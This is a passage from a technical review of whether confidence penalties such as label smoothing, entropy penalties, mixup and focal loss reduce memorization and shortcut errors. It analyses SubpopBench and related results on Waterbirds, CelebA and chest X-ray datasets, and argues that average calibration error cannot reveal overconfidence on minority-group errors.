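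Label smoothing keeps the model's confidence on a memorized example near the 95% target, and the entropy penalty keeps it near 78%. At a given confidence, each loss is the same whether the model recognized the bird or memorized the photograph.

Suppose the bird contributes 1.00 to the logit gap, the background contributes 1.94 on majority images and −1.94 on minority ones, and memorization adds 3.88 to each minority training image. Every training image then has a gap of 2.94, which is the label-smoothing target, so the shortcut remains. A new waterbird on land gets no memorized contribution, so its gap is −0.94 and the network calls it a landbird with 72% confidence.

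Confidence in this error is below the 95% on majority images because the network still uses some evidence of the bird, not because it detects that the shortcut is misleading. A network that had learned more about backgrounds and less about birds would meet the same training targets and be more confident in the same error.

LogitNorm does little to prevent memorization at its default setting of τ = 0.04. With two classes, the model reaches 99% confidence in training when the normalized logit gap is only 13% of its maximum, so a small change in the direction of the logit vector is enough to fit a minority image.

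Mixup makes memorization harder because the network trains on each image blended with different partners, at different strengths and with different targets, so memorizing one image and its label doesn't fit all the blends. This effect is weak when the mixing is mild. At α = 0.2, one image makes up over 99% of the blend in about 42% of cases, so the network still trains on many images almost unchanged. The figure is 19% at α = 0.4 and 2% at α = 1. Thulasidasan and colleagues found the best average calibration at α between 0.2 and 0.4, so tuning mixup for calibration may select a setting that still allows a lot of memorization.

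Mixup also treats the two Waterbirds classes differently. A random partner is a landbird 77% of the time, so waterbirds on land get a softened target in 77% of their blends, compared with 23% for landbirds. Mixup could keep the network from memorizing the rare waterbirds and still leave it too likely to predict "landbird".

### Why preventing memorization is not enough

In Bayat and colleagues' linear model, preventing memorization of the exceptions makes the model learn the core feature, the bird, because that feature is simple and always predicts the right label. Earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show that real networks may instead fail to learn the minority images. These experiments compared standard training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, under three kinds of regularization. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of both methods on Waterbirds,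 in percent.

| Regularization | Standard, training data | Standard, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight decay | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

Strong weight decay and early stopping both prevented the standard network from fitting all its training data. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 40 points to 14 with weight decay and to less than one with early stopping. But the network then misclassified most minority images in training as well as in testing, because it reduced the average loss by fitting the majority.

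Group DRO was trained under the same limits, but it kept the weight on the group with the highest loss. The network couldn't memorize or ignore that group's images, and test accuracy improved. On CelebA, strong weight decay raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7% but lowered that of standard training from 41.1% to 37.8%. On MultiNLI, however, more weight decay left group DRO's worst-group accuracy the same or lowered it, although early stopping raised it from 66.4% to 77.7%.

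Weight decay removed a faint shortcut in Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, but strong weight decay on Waterbirds made standard training much worse for the minority, which limits what one can conclude from those experiments. Confidence penalties may not cause the same harm, since label smoothing and the entropy penalty still push the prediction for every training image toward the correct class. But they also minimize an average loss over all images, so if the network can't fit everything, nothing in them protects the minority.

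### Methods that use memorization as a signal

Bayat and colleagues propose a method that changes what the network has to learn from each example. They first train two auxiliary networks on random halves of the data. Each predicts the half it hasn't seen, so its predictions don't benefit from memorization. The main network then trains with the loss

−log softmax(z + log q)_y

where z contains its own logits and q contains the auxiliary predictions, after a correction for how often they are right. The main network uses only z on new images.

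Suppose the auxiliary prediction is 95% "landbird" for any land background. For a landbird on land, the combined prediction already gives the correct class 95% when the main network's logits are equal, so the main network has little left to learn. For a waterbird on land, the main network's "waterbird" logit must exceed its "landbird" logit by 2.94 to bring the combined prediction to 50%. Minority examples therefore matter much more to the loss, whereas label smoothing sets the same target confidence for both groups.

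When group labels were used only to choose among trained models, the method's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for standard training. Without any group labels, it still reached 88.1% and 89.9%, but on CivilComments it rose only from 67.2% to 68.1%. On Waterbirds, self-influence was lower than under standard training and similar in the majority and minority groups, so the network seems to have memorized less.

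Two studies from 2026 suggest that changing the training examples can also work. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trains one network to learn the shortcut and a second to learn what the first one misses. For Waterbirds images, it uses each network's accumulated loss to score the difficulty of the background and the bird separately, then uses those scores to select a small training set. Standard training on a selected tenth of the dataset, with no confidence penalty, improved worst-group accuracy by about 11%.

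The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared several ways to correct a network that already relies on a shortcut, using small datasets with very few exceptions to the shortcut. The most consistent method added altered copies of training images that break the link between the shortcut and the label. The network then has many more exceptions to learn from, so it is harder for it to fit each one individually.

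The same study found that tuning was unreliable when the validation data contained few minority examples. Confidence penalties have this problem too, because the useful value of α, β or γ depends on whether the network is learning the core feature or memorizing exceptions. Training accuracy can't distinguish the two, since both fit the training data. With few minority images in the validation set, one or two changed predictions could change which penalty strength looks best.

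## What group-shift benchmarks have measured

SubpopBench, by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of training methods on small groups, covering 20 methods and 12 datasets. Two of the methods, mixup and focal loss, restrain confidence. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained with the best one under three random seeds. They report both worst-group accuracy and ECE, so their results show whether the two improve together.

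### How SubpopBench chooses its models

The scores depend on how much the developer knows about the groups. In the most favorable version of the benchmark, group labels are available throughout, and Yang and colleagues choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. No real developer could do this, so these scores are a best case for each method. Because they don't consider calibration when choosing, other settings of the same method might have a lower ECE.

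In the least favorable version, where the groups are unknown, Yang and colleagues choose models by accuracy on the worst class in the validation data. On six of the datasets, stopping training by this rule lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with the ideal choice, while stopping by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

### Mixup and focal loss against standard training

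The table uses the most favorable version. Worst-group accuracy is in percent, ECE is in percentage points, and the ± values are standard deviations over the three runs.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, mixup | Worst group, focal loss | ECE, standard | ECE, mixup | ECE, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 78.2 ± 0.4 | 71.6 ± 0.8 | 12.9 ± 1.7 | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 6.9 ± 0.1 |
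| CelebA | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 57.8 ± 0.8 | 59.1 ± 2.0 | 3.3 ± 0.5 | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 3.2 ± 0.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 66.1 ± 1.3 | 62.0 ± 1.0 | 8.1 ± 0.2 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 6.7 ± 0.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 69.4 ± 0.7 | 8.1 ± 0.3 | 9.4 ± 0.9 | 4.4 ± 1.0 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.8 | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 6.3 ± 0.9 | 2.3 ± 0.1 | 5.2 ± 1.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 68.1 ± 0.9 | 68.7 ± 0.4 | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 0.2 | 10.1 ± 0.6 |
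| CheXpert | 50.2 ± 3.8 | 37.4 ± 3.5 | 42.1 ± 4.0 | 8.6 ± 0.4 | 16.1 ± 9.0 | 16.1 ± 1.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.0 | 11.5 ± 0.6 |

MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, with cats more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. The last three rows are chest X-ray datasets. On MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the task is to say whether an X-ray shows any disease. The groups combine the label with race and gender, so the worst-group scores measure differences between demographic groups, not errors caused by a device such as a chest drain. CXRMultisite does have a built-in shortcut, the hospital that took the X-ray.

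On four of the first five datasets, mixup improved either worst-group accuracy or ECE and worsened the other. Focal loss did the same on three. Some of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs, but the mixup result on MetaShift is fairly clear, with ECE falling by almost two thirds and worst-group accuracy dropping by 1.6 points.

The Waterbirds results are the most encouraging, since both methods improved both scores. Mixup's gain of 9.1 points is more convincing than focal loss's gain of 2.5 points, which is well within the large variation among the standard runs.

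Some of these differences depend on the choice of settings. When group labels are unavailable, the penalized models' disadvantage on CelebA nearly disappears, with standard training reaching only 57.6% accuracy in the worst group, against 57.8% for mixup and 56.9% for focal loss. On MultiNLI, focal loss goes from 2.6 points ahead of standard training to 4.0 points behind. Mixup keeps its advantage on Waterbirds, with 77.5% against 69.1% for standard training.

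Across all 12 datasets in this version, worst-group accuracy averages 59.9% for standard training, 60.0% for mixup and 57.9% for focal loss. Mixup helps on some datasets and hurts on others.

Results on two of the medical datasets warrant caution because their scores are hard to reconcile. Without group labels, the standard model's worst-group accuracy is 50.1% on CXRMultisite and 80.4% on MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict from hospital notes whether a patient will die. With the ideal choice of settings, the published figures are only 0.0% and 18.7%, yet more information shouldn't make the best available result so much worse. Leaving out both datasets barely changes the comparison, with averages of 58.8%, 58.8% and 57.4%.

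### Focal loss helps calibration with many classes and hurts it on medical data

Focal loss raised ECE on all three X-ray datasets and on MIMICNotes, where it rose from 2.1 to 8.1 points. All four are two-class tasks in which the input often leaves the right answer uncertain. Charoenphakdee and colleagues' theory predicts underconfidence on such tasks.

Focal loss lowered expected calibration error on three datasets with more than two classes. It fell from 8.1 to 4.4 points on MultiNLI, from 10.4 to 4.8 on NICO++ (60 object categories), and from 5.8 to 4.4 on ImageNetBG (nine classes of photographs with swapped backgrounds). Worst-group accuracy rose on MultiNLI but fell slightly on the other two.

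### How much confidence fell

SubpopBench doesn't report average confidence, but its accuracy and ECE figures put bounds on it. ECE is at least as large as the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE.

On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 84.1% for standard training, 89.5% for mixup and 89.3% for focal loss. Adding ECE to accuracy gives upper limits on average confidence of 97.0%, 96.5% and 96.2%. Average confidence would equal these limits if the models were overconfident at every confidence level, which is plausible because half the test images come from minority groups. In that case, mixup and focal loss lowered average confidence by less than one percentage point, and nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy.

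Under the same assumption, the results look different on MultiNLI, where focal loss lowered confidence and mixup may have raised it. Average confidence was 89.0% with standard training, 85.1% with focal loss and 90.8% with mixup, while accuracy stayed between 80.7% and 81.4%.

LDAM, another method in the benchmark, uses a loss that requires larger margins for rare classes, and it lowered confidence far more. On CelebA, its accuracy was 94.5% and its ECE was 28.3 points. At most 5.5 of those points can come from overconfidence, because only 5.5% of the answers were wrong. Average confidence was therefore no higher than about 77%, compared with at least 92% for standard training. Accuracy on the worst group, blond men, was 59.6%, slightly below the standard model's 62.6%, so the large drop in confidence did not improve it.

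### Every pneumonia patient misclassified, with an ECE of 0.3

On CXRMultisite, the standard network classified every patient as healthy. Because 98.3% of the patients are healthy, its accuracy was 98.3% and its ECE was only 0.3 points, although it missed every case of pneumonia.

This failure happens to reveal how the network ranked its errors. When every answer is "healthy", confidence is the predicted probability of being healthy, the correct answers are the healthy patients, and the errors are the sick ones. The AUROC for telling sick patients from healthy ones is then also the AUROC for telling errors from correct answers. It was 93.1% for standard training, 92.9% for mixup and 93.2% for focal loss. (The focal-loss network called a few patients sick, too few to affect the comparison.)

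Focal loss therefore left the ranking almost unchanged. By the same reasoning as for LDAM, average confidence under focal loss was between about 87% and 90%, roughly 8 to 12 points lower than under standard training. This is close to the uniform shrinkage that the skeptic predicts.

Most of the network's 93% AUROC could come from the shortcut, so it is weak evidence that the network ranked its errors well. One hospital supplies 90% of the pneumonia patients, and the other supplies 90% of the healthy ones. A classifier that used only the hospital would have an AUROC of 90%. At the hospital with few cases, about 0.2% of the training images show pneumonia, so this classifier would label a pneumonia patient there healthy with 99.8% confidence. The minority errors would be among its most confident predictions, as they were for the classifier that used only the background in Waterbirds.

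### Why balanced training raises ECE on CelebA but lowers it on Waterbirds

Methods that use group labels improved performance on the worst group far more than mixup or focal loss did. The table shows three of these group-label methods. Reweighting gives each group the same total weight in the loss. Last-layer retraining refits only the final layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

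| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, ECE | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 12.9 ± 1.7 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 9.1 ± 2.2 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 8.0 ± 0.9 |
| Reweighting by group | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 89.7 ± 0.2 | 7.9 ± 0.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 7.1 ± 0.6 | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 8.9 ± 0.1 |

All three methods lowered ECE on Waterbirds but more than doubled it on CelebA, probably because the two test sets have different mixes of groups. Only 2% of the men in CelebA's training data are blond, but with equal group weights the network trains as if half of them were. It then overestimates the probability of "blond" on test data with the natural proportions. With reweighting, only 63.2% of the people the network called blond were blond, down from 76.4% under standard training. The Waterbirds test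 set is balanced across backgrounds, so training the network to ignore the background should improve its calibration there.

A model can therefore make fewer shortcut errors and still have a higher ECE. Choosing a CelebA model by ECE would rule out all three of these methods.

### Why average ECE can't reveal confidence on minority errors

Only 180 of the 19,962 images in CelebA's standard test set show blond men. At 62.6% accuracy on this group, the standard model misclassifies about 67 of them. Suppose a penalty lowered confidence in all 67 errors from 95% to 55% and changed nothing else. This would greatly help a user who wants to catch those errors, but average confidence over the test set would fall by only 0.13 percentage points.

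ECE can change more than average confidence because the images also move to a different confidence bin. But it could change by at most 0.5 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs of standard training, so even eliminating overconfidence on these errors could go unnoticed.

A serious failure can also leave ECE almost unchanged. MMD, one of the methods in SubpopBench, is meant to give the network's features the same distribution in every group. On CelebA, its ECE was 3.6 points, close to the 3.3 of standard training, but its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%, compared with 62.6% for standard training.

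ECE is more sensitive to minority groups on Waterbirds, where they make up half of the test images. But it still doesn't measure whether confidence ranks correct predictions above errors, a question that SubpopBench leaves open and Choi and colleagues' selective-classification results on Waterbirds address.

### Label smoothing and entropy penalties under other kinds of shift

SubpopBench doesn't include label smoothing, an entropy penalty or LogitNorm. The closest recent study that covers the first two is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025). They trained 420 models on eight image tasks and tested them under changes such as a new scanner, a different tissue stain, or kinds of animal absent from training. They compared cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, and label smoothing combined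 with the entropy penalty.

Combining label smoothing with the entropy penalty worked best when the models' probabilities were not adjusted further. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on the shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. In two of them, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone.

Every task used the same strengths, 0.05 for label smoothing and 0.1 for the entropy penalty. With two classes and no uncertainty about the label, the loss under label smoothing alone is lowest at 97.5% confidence. An entropy penalty of this weight hardly limits a model's confidence by itself, but adding it to label smoothing lowers that optimum to about 96.4%.

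Two findings support the skeptic's view. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was similar for all the losses, so calibration improved mainly because the models' confidence changed, not because their predictions got better. And once Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated the trained models, for example with temperature scaling, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy. Rescaling the standard model's confidence gave much the same average benefit as changing the loss.

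Among models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks, the combination gave the best calibration on shifted data in six tasks, but in three of those it worsened calibration on data like the training set. This is the expected result if the combination lowered confidence everywhere, which would improve calibration where accuracy has fallen but worsen it elsewhere.

These results don't settle what happens to shortcut errors, because the main comparisons use ECE and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and true labels), each averaged over a whole test set. A loss could match temperature scaling on both metrics and still rank a small group's errors differently.

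### What recent group-robustness studies report

Some newer work measures uncertainty within groups, but it doesn't test confidence penalties. Octadion and colleagues compared standard training with four methods that give more weight to minority or poorly fitted examples. In the CLIP experiment on Waterbirds, the standard model's prediction sets contained the true label for only 51% of the worst group. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this to 85% with the same shared threshold for all groups. Training can therefore make a model's scores more reliable for a minority group, at least when it uses group labels.

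Researchers still usually compare new methods by accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reuses several of SubpopBench's baseline scores, but its main comparison includes only average and worst-group accuracy. Its method, which penalizes reliance on differences between groups of the same class, reaches 91.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates its method by worst-group accuracy. Jo, Kim and colleagues point out that mislabeled examples also have high losses, so methods that emphasize high-loss examples can emphasize wrong labels. Their point is about methods that use a preliminary model to select or reweight examples, but focal loss might have the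 same problem.

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare label smoothing, entropy penalties and LogitNorm on shortcut datasets while reporting confidence separately for correct and wrong predictions on minority groups.

Such a benchmark would also need enough minority test images. With 67 errors and 113 correct answers among CelebA's blond men, an AUROC of 0.70 within the group has a standard error of about 0.04, so modest differences between methods would be hard to detect. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, so a model with 69% accuracy on them would make about 200 errors, and the standard error would fall to about 0.02.
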